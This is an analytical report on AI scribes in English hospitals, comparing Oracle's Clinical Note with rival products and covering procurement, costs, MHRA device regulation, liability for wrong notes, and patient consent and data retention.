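An accurate note can also hide an interpreter's mistake. In another scene, the doctor advised two extra-strength paracetamol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes correctly recorded six, so nobody reading the note could have known about the mistake. A patient who followed the interpreter's advice day and night would have taken more than the safe daily dose.

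NHS England tells trusts to confirm that a scribe works well for staff and patients with different accents. Neither Barts nor Imperial has published such results for Clinical Note. An easy first step would be to compare how heavily clinicians edit the drafts for patients who do and don't need an interpreter. Much heavier editing for one group would be a clear warning, but light editing wouldn't prove that the drafts were accurate, since clinicians may miss errors.

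## Why trusts choose Oracle's tool or a rival

A hospital that runs Millennium, Oracle's record system, can use Oracle's AI scribe, Clinical Note, or buy one from another company and connect it to Millennium. The evidence on time and errors doesn't settle the choice, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of Clinical Note with a rival. Trusts' public reasons for their choices have mostly been about safety and how well a product fits the record system.

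### Replacing the apps that clinicians found for themselves

Barts Health explained its choice by saying that building the tool into Millennium would make its clinics "more reliable and efficient than individual clinicians using alternative tools on the market". With a single tool, the trust can train everyone the same way and knows where to look when a note goes missing. If consultants each choose their own app, the IT department may not know which apps are in use.

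Before Imperial's pilot, people there had been using unregulated products, perhaps developed for private practice, Deirdre Lyons said on Perspectives on Health Tech. She said that "no one knew what those tools were doing". Such tools were a problem elsewhere too. NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote to NHS organisations in June 2025 telling them to stop using unregistered scribes, according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* (2025).

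Lyons described Oracle's tool as a regulated product that met all requirements. In February 2026, when the podcast came out, Oracle was still preparing its submission to the supplier registry, so she may have meant Imperial's own checks. Imperial had set up a steering group to review new digital products more than a year earlier.

These are good reasons for a trust to provide one scribe and support it properly, but weaker reasons to choose Oracle's, because any product the trust bought for everyone would solve the same problem. In Lyrebird Health's *Four South West London NHS Trusts Deploy Lyrebird to 20,000 Clinicians* (2026), Martin Ellis, the chief digital information officer for the NHS in south-west London, makes nearly the same argument as Barts, though his trusts bought Lyrebird. He says clinicians there were already using the technology, "but not technology that's supported by IT".

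### South-west London's contract with Lyrebird

Lyrebird's customers in south-west London are St George's, Epsom and St Helier, Croydon, and Kingston and Richmond. They are the closest comparison with Barts because they also run Millennium. They aim to have 10,000 clinicians using the scribe in the first year, half the eventual total.

According to Lyrebird Health, the scribe reads the patient's personal details, medicines, allergies and medical history from Millennium, writes notes and care plans back into it, and can fill in forms. Clinicians open it through an MPage, a page inside Millennium that can display other software. If this works as the company describes, doctors in Croydon should need to copy and paste no more than doctors at Barts do.

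The contract also includes automated clinical coding and the recording of referral to treatment (RTT) data, neither of which Oracle mentioned when it launched Clinical Note in the UK. RTT is the NHS's measure of how long patients wait between a referral and the start of treatment. After each appointment, somebody has to record whether the patient's waiting-time clock is still running. The clock keeps running if a surgeon orders a diagnostic scan, and stops when treatment begins. Digital Health reports that Lyrebird's software will record this automatically. That would save clerical work, but a mistake could be serious, since a patient whose clock stopped too early might drop off the waiting list.

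| | Barts | South-west London |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record system | Millennium | Millennium |
| AI scribe | Clinical Note | Lyrebird |
| Clinicians | About 250 in the pilot, no published target for the rollout | Up to 20,000 over four years |
| Drafts go straight into the record | Yes | Yes |
| Clinical coding | Not announced for the UK | In the contract |
| Waiting-time data | Not announced for the UK | In the contract |

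Lyrebird's contract is evidence that a trust can connect a scribe to Millennium without buying it from Oracle. It isn't evidence that Lyrebird beat Oracle, because it isn't clear that Oracle competed. Lyrebird announced the contract on 1 April 2026, only seven weeks after Oracle put Clinical Note on sale in the UK. The trusts must have drawn up their requirements well before then, when Oracle's tool was still in its pilot.

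The purchase also took a lot of work. Health Innovation Network South London's *Procuring Emerging Technologies in the NHS* (2026) describes how the organisation, which helps the NHS adopt new technology, supported the purchase by reviewing the market and holding an event where suppliers and trusts could question each other. Staff from all four trusts then tested the business case in three review sessions. The trusts shortened their very long first specification after comparing what they wanted with what suppliers could deliver. Finally, they bought through the Crown Commercial Service's purchasing system for AI, a government list of approved suppliers.

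The hardest part of the business case was deciding which financial benefits the trusts could confidently quantify. Health Innovation Network South London says the evidence was too new to attribute some of them to AI scribes. Pilots at Kingston and Richmond and at St George's informed the discussions. St George's had good results with TORTUS in its emergency department but ended up with Lyrebird.

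The rollout is at an early stage, so reaching 10,000 clinicians within a year looks ambitious. Kingston and Richmond NHS Foundation Trust told patients in *We're using technology to improve your care* that it would start in late July 2026 with its emergency department and two outpatient specialties, gastroenterology and gynaecology. Croydon plans to introduce the scribe in its emergency department and outpatient clinics during 2026/27, according to HTN's *RPA, ambient voice, PACS and maternity EPR upgrades at Croydon Health Services* (2026).

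### North-west London is still looking

Imperial and the three other trusts in the North West London Acute Provider Collaborative have been trying to buy an AI note-taker for more than a year. HTN's *North West London Acute Provider Collaborative shares updates on digital transformation* reported on 13 August 2025 that their board had received an update on an ambient voice pilot. The collaborative published its notice to suppliers on 18 August, with Imperial as the contact for enquiries, and was moving towards evaluation by about April 2026.

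Then, in about October 2026, HTN ran the headline "North West London trusts invite suppliers to help shape upcoming AVT procurement". Buyers normally ask for this help before they invite bids. If these are the same four trusts, they seem to have gone back to an earlier stage, and the first attempt probably ended without a contract. The invitation could also concern a separate purchase. There is no sign that the collaborative has awarded a contract to Oracle or anyone else.

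The wait may work in Oracle's favour. Some clinicians at each of the four trusts already use its tool and will want a good reason to learn another, so a rival could lose even if it writes slightly better notes. The collaborative could get a fair comparison by asking clinicians who have used neither product to try both.

### Accurx and Heidi in the Midlands

Other trusts have bought separate scribes on a large scale. University Hospitals of Leicester and the University Hospitals of Northamptonshire Group jointly chose one from Accurx, a British company, for 10,000 clinicians. Health Tech Digital's *Rollout of ambient voice technology across UHL UHN* reports that the trusts hope the time saved will help reduce waiting lists.

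The largest agreement is with Heidi. In July 2026, NHS England's *Midlands leads the way on ambient voice technology* announced that the region had selected Heidi's scribe for all 1,239 of its GP practices and more than 70,000 clinicians at 15 acute and community trusts. The Dudley Group NHS Foundation Trust's *NHS launches largest ever procurement of AI clinical documentation* explains that the agreement is a framework, which lets each organisation buy without running its own competition, and that Heidi is the only supplier on it. The 70,000 are therefore clinicians who could get the scribe, and far fewer may be using it.

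Dudley had tried the scribe first. NHS England reports that documentation time fell by 80% in its Same Day Emergency Care unit and that a six-month backlog of rheumatology letters shrank to 14 days. It doesn't say how Dudley measured the 80%, or compare the unit with one that had no scribe. The backlog figure is easier to believe because a backlog is simple to count, although extra secretarial help could have cleared some of it.

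Dudley also wrote a safety case and a business case that other trusts can reuse. This saves a lot of repeated work, especially for GP practices, which would struggle to run a procurement like south-west London's. But trusts can't use the framework to compare suppliers.

Oracle's tool would not have suited a purchase like this. Clinical Note works inside Millennium, but organisations across a region use many different record systems, so a regional buyer that wants one product for everyone has to choose a separate tool. For example, University Hospitals Birmingham, a Midlands trust, has an EPR built in-house, and HTN (2026) reported in May that the trust was seeking a scribe to work with it.

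### What the scribes cost

Clinical Note appears to have no public contract notice or price. Barts Health did not say how much it was spending when it announced its rollout. This may be because a trust can add the tool to its existing Millennium contract without a separate notice. Adding it this way would be quicker than the process in south-west London, but would also give the trust less reason to look at rivals.

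Contracts Finder (2026), the government's website for public contracts, lists Accurx's Leicester and Northamptonshire agreement at £1,881,000, from 12 January 2026 to 14 November 2029. Divided among 10,000 clinicians, that is £188 each, or about £49 a year. If only 32% of them use it in more than half of their visits, as at the five American health systems, the cost would be about £153 a year for each frequent user.

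Even £49 pays for only about half an hour of a doctor's time at £93 an hour, the wage used in the £834 million estimate. On paper, a scribe that saved a doctor one minute a week would be worth more than its licence, but the trust would still have to find the money for it.

Installing a scribe can cost much more per person. According to Stotles' *Ambient Voice Technologies Implementation Services*, a page on a website that tracks public contracts, Croydon is paying Keystream £379,743 to help introduce Lyrebird in its emergency department, urgent treatment centre and outpatient clinics, and connect it to the record. This payment for one trust is a fifth of the value of the whole Accurx contract. If the other three trusts in south-west London paid the same, the total would be about £1.5 million, excluding licences.

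Only part of Croydon's bill is the extra cost of choosing a rival to Oracle's tool, since a hospital that chooses Clinical Note also has to prepare its systems and train its staff, as Barts did. But Oracle's customers should mostly avoid the work of connecting the tool to the patient record, so a trust comparing quotes ought to ask for that cost as a separate item.

Smaller contracts are a poor guide to what a large hospital would pay. Stotles lists an £87,500 contract for Magic Notes, a scribe from Beam Up, with unlimited users, so the price per clinician depends on how many people use it. It also lists a £25,000 contract for an extended pilot of Accurx's scribe, after a free first pilot. A free trial makes it easy to start, but by the end staff are used to the product and the supplier is in a stronger position to sell.

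### The integration requirement and national support

On 29 July 2026, NHS England and the MHRA wrote to every trust about the regulation of AI scribes. In the letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), they also told trusts to choose products that can connect to their EPR, "either natively or through full integration". Clinical Note connects natively and Lyrebird connects through full integration, so the requirement doesn't rule out either product.

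It does count against scribes that leave the clinician to copy and paste. The letter's reason is that scribes will probably take on more advanced tasks, such as creating discharge summaries and ordering tests or medicines, which need a closer link to the record than a finished note does. The letter doesn't define "full integration", so each trust will have to decide whether a product qualifies if it writes notes into Millennium but can't read the patient's list of medicines.

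NHS England also promised help with adoption, starting with outpatients, where it hopes the time saved will create extra appointments. The help includes advice on contracts, support for staff who have to change how they work, and an agreed way of measuring the benefits. Trusts that have already used a scribe successfully will form a centre of excellence to share what they have learned. Starting with outpatients suits Clinical Note, since most of its pilot use was there.

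By October, according to Jary's *New programme to support meaningful adoption of ambient voice technology* (2026), NHS England was providing money through its Frontline Productivity programme, and England's 15 health innovation networks were giving practical support. A trust can use either, both or neither. Oracle's customers don't seem to be at a disadvantage, because Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* includes scribes from EPR suppliers in its advice on the market.

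Health Innovation West Midlands also admits that the effects of AI scribes on cost and safety "are still not well understood". A national evaluation is meant to help, but the programme runs until March 2028. By then, Leicester and Northamptonshire will be more than two years into their contract, and south-west London about two years into its own. Trusts signing now could ask for the right to end their contracts in 2028, when they should have much better evidence.

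### Depending on one supplier

The best argument for buying from Oracle is that one company is responsible for the whole system. If a note fails to appear in Millennium, a trust with a separate scribe may have to work out which product is at fault while each supplier blames the other. The trust would also need to check that the two systems still worked together after each major Millennium upgrade, and HTN reported that north-west London's hospitals went through two in a single financial year. Oracle should do most of that testing for its own product. For a trust with a small IT department, this could be worth more than automated coding.

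One disadvantage of choosing Oracle's tool is that the trust becomes more dependent on Oracle. Replacing an EPR is slow and expensive, so Oracle already has a strong position when a contract comes up for renewal. Barts could replace Clinical Note and keep Millennium, but it would have to pay for a new connection, repeat its safety checks and retrain its clinicians. Croydon's bill gives some idea of the cost. If Barts replaced Millennium, it would probably have to replace Clinical Note too, whereas a trust with a separate product might be able to keep its scribe.

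A trust that buys a separate scribe still depends on Oracle. Lyrebird reaches its users through Oracle's Millennium, and Oracle now sells a competing product. Nothing suggests that Oracle has made the connection difficult, but a trust in this position would be wise to get both companies to commit in writing to maintaining it.

A smaller supplier could run out of money, which is much less likely to happen to Oracle. In the autumn of 2026, a few months after the Midlands made Heidi its sole supplier, HTN reported that the company was cutting its workforce by 18%. Plenty of growing companies cut staff, and Heidi may be financially sound, but a region that has put 1,239 practices on one framework needs a plan in case its supplier fails.

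A trust that uses Oracle's tool also has to wait for Oracle to bring new functions to the UK, such as the orders Milton Keynes wants to add. South-west London's contract includes coding, which puts it in a stronger position if the software works.

Control over updates may matter most for safety. Dominic Cavlan was pleased with how quickly Oracle made changes at Barts, but quick changes can also make a product worse. A change to the language model can alter every note without any visible change to the interface. Asgari and colleagues found that the number of major errors varied widely between versions of TORTUS's software.

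NHS England says contracts should let trusts monitor performance and manage changes in functionality, including when the supplier updates the AI model. Neither Barts nor Oracle has said whether their agreement does so. This right is useful only if the trust can detect a change. For example, it could keep a few dozen recordings of acted consultations, run them through the scribe before and after each update, and compare the notes. A trust could do this with Oracle's tool or a rival's if the contract guarantees notice of the update and access to a test version.

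## Which UK rules apply to AI scribes

No regulator tests an ordinary AI scribe before an English hospital starts using it. The supplier and the trust each assess the risks under two NHS safety standards, and NHS England also provides guidance and a registry of suppliers. Medical device law covers only some scribes, and in July 2026 the MHRA, which regulates medical devices, explained which ones. Neither NHS England nor the MHRA appears to have published a ruling on Clinical Note, so readers have to work out how the general rules apply to it from Oracle's statements about the product.

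### The two safety cases

A clinical safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough to use in patient care. Under the standard DCB0129, the supplier writes one for its product, and under DCB0160, the trust writes another for how it will use the product. Both standards apply whether or not the scribe is a medical device, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summary of the rules by the law firm Bird & Bird.

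The trust needs its own safety case because the supplier can't foresee local conditions. Oracle should know how often its software drops a medicine from a note, but it can't be expected to know how noisy a particular emergency department is or how many patients there need an interpreter. NHS England tells trusts to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log. One hazard might be that a note lists a drug the patient no longer takes. The log entry would give the possible causes (a misheard word or an outdated record in Millennium), the harm that could follow, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

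The main safeguard against a hazard like this is the clinician's check before signing the note. The published research doesn't establish how well clinicians check, so a trust that relies on this safeguard ought to test it, for example by comparing some signed notes with the recordings.

NHS England advises trusts to ask for the supplier's safety case and for evidence of the tool's error and omission rates. Neither Oracle nor the pilot trusts appear to have published a safety case for Clinical Note. They may well have thorough ones, because a supplier can show its safety case to buyers without publishing it.

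### What NHS England expects of trusts

NHS England first published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025, and the version for trusts' technology leaders is now in its third edition, dated 29 July 2026. It allows pilots of up to four months, but the supplier must still meet every requirement during a pilot.

North-west London may have exceeded that limit, since its trusts' board was already discussing a pilot in August 2025 and Imperial was still trialling Oracle's tool in February 2026. These may have been separate trials, though, and it isn't clear when NHS England introduced the limit.

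NHS England wants trusts to audit notes once a scribe is in use, and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Oracle staff helped to run the surveys in Barts's pilot, so the trust would need a different approach.

In their joint letter of July 2026, NHS England and the MHRA also asked boards to make sure staff know how to report incidents and someone checks whether each new function changes the product's legal status. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, may look at staff training and incident reporting.

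### The supplier registry and Oracle's absence from it

The registry opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, listed in HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry*. To join, a supplier must submit an assessment against the NHS's general criteria for digital products, evidence that its scribe has brought benefits in the NHS, a video of the product's functions and a price list. NHS organisations can then read the evidence instead of each collecting it themselves.

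Suppliers on the registry certify their own compliance, and NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" on what they send, so a listing doesn't mean a product is approved. *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (NHS England, 2026) states that NHS England doesn't endorse any of the suppliers and that the registry isn't a commercial framework. A trust that chooses a supplier from the registry still has to run its own purchase and do its own safety work.

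NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026), last edited on 8 October, lists 30 suppliers, including Accurx, Heidi, Lyrebird and TORTUS. Oracle is not one of them, and it was not among the first 19.

Oracle told Computer Weekly in February that it was preparing its submission to NHS England's supplier registry. Since then, neither Oracle nor the pilot trusts seem to have explained why it is not listed. Oracle may never have applied, or it may still be waiting for a decision. NHS England reviews applications in the order they arrive, and it has added other suppliers since February. Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England’s supplier registry* (2026) put the total at 23 on 28 April. If Oracle applied soon after February, the queue alone probably doesn't explain the delay.

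Supplying electronic patient record (EPR) systems doesn't exclude Oracle from NHS England's registry of AI scribes. In the notice inviting applications, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, NHS England welcomes EPR suppliers because their presence would help trusts compare an EPR's own scribe with separate products.

Clinical Note's absence from the registry doesn't show that it is unsafe, or that Barts broke a rule by adopting it. Trusts make the final decision, and NHS England describes the registry as supporting their own checks. But while a trust can read evidence about Lyrebird in NHS England's library, it has to get the same kind of evidence about Clinical Note from Oracle. It also can't assume that Oracle has gathered evidence of benefits in the NHS.

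### From Class I to no class at all

In June 2025, seven months before the registry opened, NHS England told trusts to stop using unregistered scribes. The instruction was about medical device status. According to SSLMCs, a group of committees that represent GPs, NHS England required at least Class I status for any scribe that summarised consultations.

Class I is the lowest-risk class of medical device, and makers can declare for themselves that these devices meet the rules. From Class IIa upwards, an approved body (an organisation authorised to assess devices) must certify them. Oracle told Computer Weekly in February 2026 that it had self-certified Clinical Note as a Class I device with the UKCA mark, which is used for products sold in Great Britain. This statement appears to be the only public evidence of the tool's status. It probably explains why Deirdre Lyons of Imperial called the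 tool a "regulated product" that month, even though it wasn't on the registry.

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA set out a narrower view in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA looks for that intention in the instructions, labelling and promotional material. It doesn't treat software as a device merely because doctors use it or because it contains a large language model. A scribe that only transcribes and summarises for a clinician to check is therefore not a medical device.

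Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this a clarification of how the MHRA already applied the law, while the Royal College of Physicians (RCP), the professional body for hospital doctors, calls it a departure from earlier NHS guidance. Both are right, because the MHRA was interpreting the same regulations as before, but NHS England dropped a requirement of its own. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, from another law firm, traces the confusion to ambiguous MHRA guidance on digital mental health tools in February 2025. NHS England then published guidance that in effect treated every AI scribe as a medical device.

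NHS England's requirements are still partly unclear. It now tells trusts to check for MHRA registration "as applicable", but its notice inviting suppliers to join the registry, in a version published on the same day as the MHRA guidance, still requires Class I status. Taken literally, the notice requires suppliers to register as a medical device a product that the MHRA says isn't one. NHS England may just not have updated the wording, but a supplier hoping to join would be wise to ask.

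The MHRA guidance covers England, Wales and Scotland. Oracle launched Clinical Note across the UK, but EU device law applies in Northern Ireland. Bristows says the EU has yet to publish definitive guidance on AI scribes.

### The MHRA's nine examples and Oracle's functions

The MHRA illustrates the boundary with nine imaginary products. The last column of this table is an interpretation based on how Oracle describes the product's functions, and the MHRA has not endorsed it.

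| Example | What the product does | Medical device? | Closest Oracle function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Transcribes the consultation | No | The first stage of Clinical Note |
| 2 | Summarises the consultation for the clinician to check | No | Note drafting, on sale in the UK |
| 3 | Sorts information into medicine lists, order sets and similar forms for the clinician to confirm | No | Order drafting, US only |
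| 4 | Suggests codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No | Coding, US only |
| 5 | Drafts letters or discharge summaries from the conversation and the record | No | Letter drafting, and notes that draw on the record |
| 6 | Summarises, and offers diagnoses or treatments as optional "insights" | Yes | None announced for Clinical Note |
| 7 | Only summarises, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes | Depends on Oracle's marketing |
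| 8 | Saves notes without review, then chooses and orders tests itself | Yes | None announced |
| 9 | Drafts a report from dictation or conversation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes | None announced for Clinical Note |

Note drafting is the simplest case. When the surgeon says aloud that she suspects osteoarthritis and the software writes it down, the software hasn't diagnosed anything. If she had described only the symptoms and the draft said "osteoarthritis", the note would contain a diagnosis that nobody had made. One such fabrication wouldn't make the product a medical device, since the MHRA says unintended outputs don't in themselves create a new intended purpose. The agency does expect makers to design their products to prevent such outputs.

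For letters, the MHRA similarly allows the software to add information from the patient's record, as long as the clinician reviews the draft and the software isn't meant to recommend anything new.

Whether suggesting codes is clerical work depends on what the software uses as evidence. It is clerical if the doctor says "type 2 diabetes" and the software suggests the matching code. If the patient mentions only metformin and blood sugar, software that suggested a diabetes code would be deducing a diagnosis, which the MHRA's example rules out. It isn't clear whether Oracle's American coding function relies only on conditions that somebody has named, and an NHS version would raise the same question.

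Order drafting is harder to classify. If a surgeon says she wants an X-ray of the right knee, a draft order for it looks much like the MHRA's example of structured information for a clinician to confirm. But Oracle's American tool also uses earlier orders and the doctor's preferences to fill in details that nobody mentioned. If a doctor says "let's restart the tablets", for example, the software might supply a dose from last year. The doctor still has to approve the order, but nobody mentioned that dose in the conversation, and it could affect the treatment. The MHRA's examples don't clearly cover this case. Milton Keynes hopes to add order drafting, so it would need an answer from Oracle on this point before switching it on.

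Clinical Note would clearly be a medical device if it placed orders autonomously. The MHRA's example is a scribe that saves its own notes, works out which tests the patient needs and orders them without human approval. Oracle has announced nothing like this for Clinical Note. Bristows thinks the example also implies that a scribe would be a device if it merely saved notes to the record without review, though the MHRA doesn't say so directly.

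### Claims in marketing

The seventh example is the most immediately relevant to suppliers. Its product works exactly like the ordinary note-drafting scribe in the second example, but the maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". In the MHRA's view, that claim alone makes it a medical device. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't help if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including on its website or in sales presentations.

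Oracle has used similar language about its own tool. On the podcast Perspectives on Health Tech in February 2026, host Tim James, a director at Oracle Health UK, described how the tool drafts notes and eases administrative work, then said that this "helps strengthen the accuracy of diagnosis and care plans". Neither doctor on the podcast said that the tool had improved their diagnoses.

James spoke five months before the MHRA published its examples. At the time, Oracle said Clinical Note was already a Class I device. He may also have meant only that better notes help doctors think. The MHRA or a court would have to decide whether a remark like this counts as a medical claim.

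Marketing can also affect a device's class. Under the rules the MHRA cites, software that allows "direct diagnosis" belongs in Class IIa, and software can meet that description if its supplier claims that it supports clinicians in diagnostic tasks. A supplier that makes this claim could therefore need a certificate from an approved body when it could otherwise have self-certified.

Oracle advertises "context-aware clinical insights" on its general page for AI agents, under the heading of clinical decision-making. The page covers a family of products, so it gives little information about Clinical Note. If Oracle added suggested diagnoses to the British tool, the sixth and ninth examples would apply.

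### The Royal College's objection

The RCP objects to treating summarising as clerical work, because it involves selecting what is important enough to include. The college calls these tools "inference machines" whose judgements about relevance can influence treatment. It also objects that two similar products may face different rules because their makers describe them differently. If a scribe's mistake contributes to harm, the college expects more of the responsibility to fall on clinicians and trusts.

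In its guidance, the MHRA explained its reasoning by comparing a scribe with software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The summary may help them make a decision, but the software's purpose is still to document the meeting. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said in Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* that the aim was to remove ambiguity and speed up the use of "lower risk tools", while keeping protections for products that support diagnosis or treatment. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the clarity in its statement *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

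The RCP is right that the software makes judgements, such as keeping the allotment in the knee patient's note and leaving out the tomatoes. The comparison with a meeting is also imperfect, because a GP who relies on the surgeon's letter wasn't in the room and can't correct it from memory, as the experts and the surgeon can. But the legal test is what the maker intends the product for, and a product can involve judgement without having a medical purpose. The college's complaint is therefore a stronger objection to the regulations than to the MHRA's reading of them.

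Even when scribes were expected to be Class I devices, no outside body had to measure their error rates, because Class I makers certify their own products. Losing Class I status matters more after the sale, when the maker of a medical device must monitor its safety in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The supplier of a scribe that isn't a device has neither duty, though it still needs a safety case. Bristows points out that the MHRA has no jurisdiction over such a product, so the regulator's expectations about preventing misuse may be difficult to enforce.

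BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that doctors critical of the ruling think it also leaves them to judge the accuracy of products that nobody has trained them to assess. One concern is compression, which makes a recording smaller by discarding sound that the software treats as unimportant. If a quiet "not" disappears before transcription, the transcript won't show that anything is missing. Oracle hasn't said how Clinical Note compresses its recordings.

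Anne Kinderlerer, the RCP's digital health lead, warns that too little regulation now could lead to a safety failure, lost confidence and much stricter rules later. She also fears a fragmented collection of tools that can't work with patient records. The second risk seems less serious, because NHS England has told trusts to buy scribes that connect to their EPR, whatever the scribes' legal status.

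The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation on 6 August 2026 that should provide more evidence on safety. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, adoption of scribes is outpacing understanding of their risks, and the routes for reporting AI-related incidents may not be mature enough to pick up new problems. Investigators will examine how scribes have contributed or could contribute to harm in adult acute hospitals, and who is accountable. They expect to report in summer 2027, by which time Barts may have extended Clinical Note well beyond its pilot.

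### Who answers for a wrong note

The July guidance left clinicians professionally responsible for the notes they approve, according to National Health Executive's *MHRA and NHS England clarify rules for AI clinical scribes*. Who must pay compensation is a separate question, which NHS England calls "complex and largely uncharted, with limited case law". Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* explains that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient could not sue the software.

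In practice, a claim would most likely fall on the trust, because it owes its patients a duty of care that it can't hand over to a supplier. NHS England warns that a trust may have to pay if nobody can establish that another party was liable, or if the supplier doesn't have enough insurance. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Complex and largely uncharted* similarly concludes that, for now, the clinician or their employer is likely to be responsible for a mistake.

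NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, says its indemnity still covers trust staff who use AI in ways their employer hasn't approved, provided they were treating NHS patients as part of their job. The consultants at Imperial who found their own apps would presumably have had this cover for their NHS work. The scheme doesn't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. It covers private patients only when the trust earns the income, so a consultant who used Clinical Note in their own private practice would need separate cover.

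A trust can try to pass some of the cost to the supplier through its contract. NHS England advises trusts to spell out who is liable for what, including when the trust has customised the product. For example, if Barts wrote its own note template with no place for stopped medicines, Oracle could argue that the omission was the trust's fault. The terms of Oracle's contracts with the pilot trusts aren't public.

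Some organisations want the law to change. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026) reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, that doctors and the NHS could be held responsible for AI tools' mistakes unless the government updates the liability rules. A national commission on AI in healthcare published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* says the commission wants AI products to be regulated throughout their life, because they can change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to another. The government had yet to respond when the MHRA published the commission's report in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

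Suppose the draft note for the man with the bad knee omitted that his GP had stopped his ibuprofen. The surgeon signed it, another hospital doctor prescribed the drug again, and the man had a stomach bleed. Under the current rules, he would probably claim against the trust, and NHS Resolution's scheme would pay if he won. The trust might then try to recover the money from Oracle, which could reply that the surgeon had approved the note. The trust would need the original draft as well as the signed note to show whether the software or the surgeon had left out the GP's decision, and the recording to show what the patient had actually said.

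## What happens to patients' consent and recordings

Patients don't have to sign anything before a clinician uses an AI scribe such as Clinical Note, but the clinician has to tell them about it and can't use it if they object. NHS England set out these rules in information governance guidance on 24 March 2026. The rules cover any AI scribe that an English hospital uses for patients' own care. The working group that reviewed the guidance included the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

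### What the clinician should say

NHS England gives clinicians a short script to adapt. The clinician explains that the tool will record the conversation and take notes, that she will check and edit them, and what she will use them for. She adds that the tool makes no decisions about care and promises that the recording won't be kept after she has checked the notes. For anything else, she refers the patient to the trust's privacy notice, its public statement of how it uses personal data.

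The script doesn't name the company that supplies the tool or mention that the patient can refuse. NHS England asks trusts to make patients aware of their right to object, but trusts can do this in writing, and a patient who missed the poster in the waiting room may not realise he has a choice. East London NHS Foundation Trust (2026), which is separate from Barts, uses nearly the same script but also asks patients to tell the clinician if they object. Other trusts would do well to copy that sentence, because a patient's silence is poor evidence of agreement if he doesn't know he can refuse.

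If a patient objects, the clinician should explain how this might affect the appointment, for example by leaving less time to talk. This is honest, since the clinician will have to type, but the patient could easily hear it as pressure to agree. North Bristol NHS Trust, which isn't a named Oracle pilot site, sets a higher standard in its own trial of an AI scribe. It tells patients that it will use the tool only with their consent, and that the appointment will continue as normal if they decline.

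Barts plans to use Clinical Note in emergency departments and later on wards, where some patients will be too ill or confused to object. The clinician should then find out whether anyone has legal authority to decide for the patient, and whether the patient has ever objected to similar technology. Otherwise, the clinician decides in the patient's best interests. Clinicians can also choose not to record a highly sensitive conversation.

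### Why the patient's agreement isn't the basis in data protection law

A trust that records a consultation must satisfy two separate bodies of law. One is the common law duty of confidentiality, which comes from court decisions and restricts what a clinician may do with information a patient gives in confidence. To meet this duty, the trust relies on implied consent. If the patient knows about the scribe and continues with the appointment, the trust can assume that the patient agrees.

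The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires a lawful basis for using personal data, but that basis doesn't have to be consent. NHS England expects trusts to rely instead on "public task", because providing healthcare is their public function, and on a provision that allows the use of health data to deliver care. A patient's agreement therefore satisfies the duty of confidentiality, but the trust's use of the data under the UK GDPR doesn't depend on it.

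A patient who changes their mind has different rights under the UK GDPR and the common law. Under the UK GDPR, they can object, but the trust can override the objection if it has "compelling legitimate grounds", and the right to have data erased may not apply. Refusing under the common law is simpler and stronger, because the trust then can't use the tool for that patient. But a refusal applies only to the future. A patient who learns the next day where their recording went can't undo what the software has already done with it, though they can still object to the trust continuing to store it.

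If a patient changes their mind about being recorded partway through an appointment, pausing the recording may not be enough. The American app sends a paused recording for processing after six hours. If the British app does the same, and the clinician only pauses it when the patient objects, it will later send everything the patient said up to that point. NHS England wants trusts to buy tools that can uphold an objection, for instance by processing nothing more once someone has objected. How Clinical Note does this isn't public.

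The national data opt-out stops the NHS from using a patient's confidential information for research and planning. It doesn't stop a clinician from using an AI scribe for that patient's own care, so patients who have opted out still have to object at the appointment if they don't want one used.

### Where the recording, transcript and notes go

Oracle and the pilot trusts have published very little about storage. According to Computer Weekly, Barts processes recordings "in the trust system", but that doesn't establish where it stores them. Cambridge University Hospitals, which isn't a named Oracle pilot site, gives its patients exact limits and tells them all the data stays on servers in the UK.

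| | Where Clinical Note keeps it | How long Clinical Note keeps it | NHS England's guidance | Cambridge's limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recording | Not published | Not published | Can delete after sign-off, unless needed to monitor the tool | 7 days |
| Transcript | Not published | Not published | Same as the recording | 30 days |
| Draft | Millennium, for the clinician to edit | Not published | Delete leftover copies elsewhere | Not stated |
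| Signed note | Millennium | As long as the health record | Keep with the health record | Not stated |

The trust should be the "controller" of all four, meaning it decides why and how to use the data. Oracle should be a "processor", which follows the trust's instructions. If Oracle made a significant part of those decisions itself, it could become a joint controller and share the legal responsibility.

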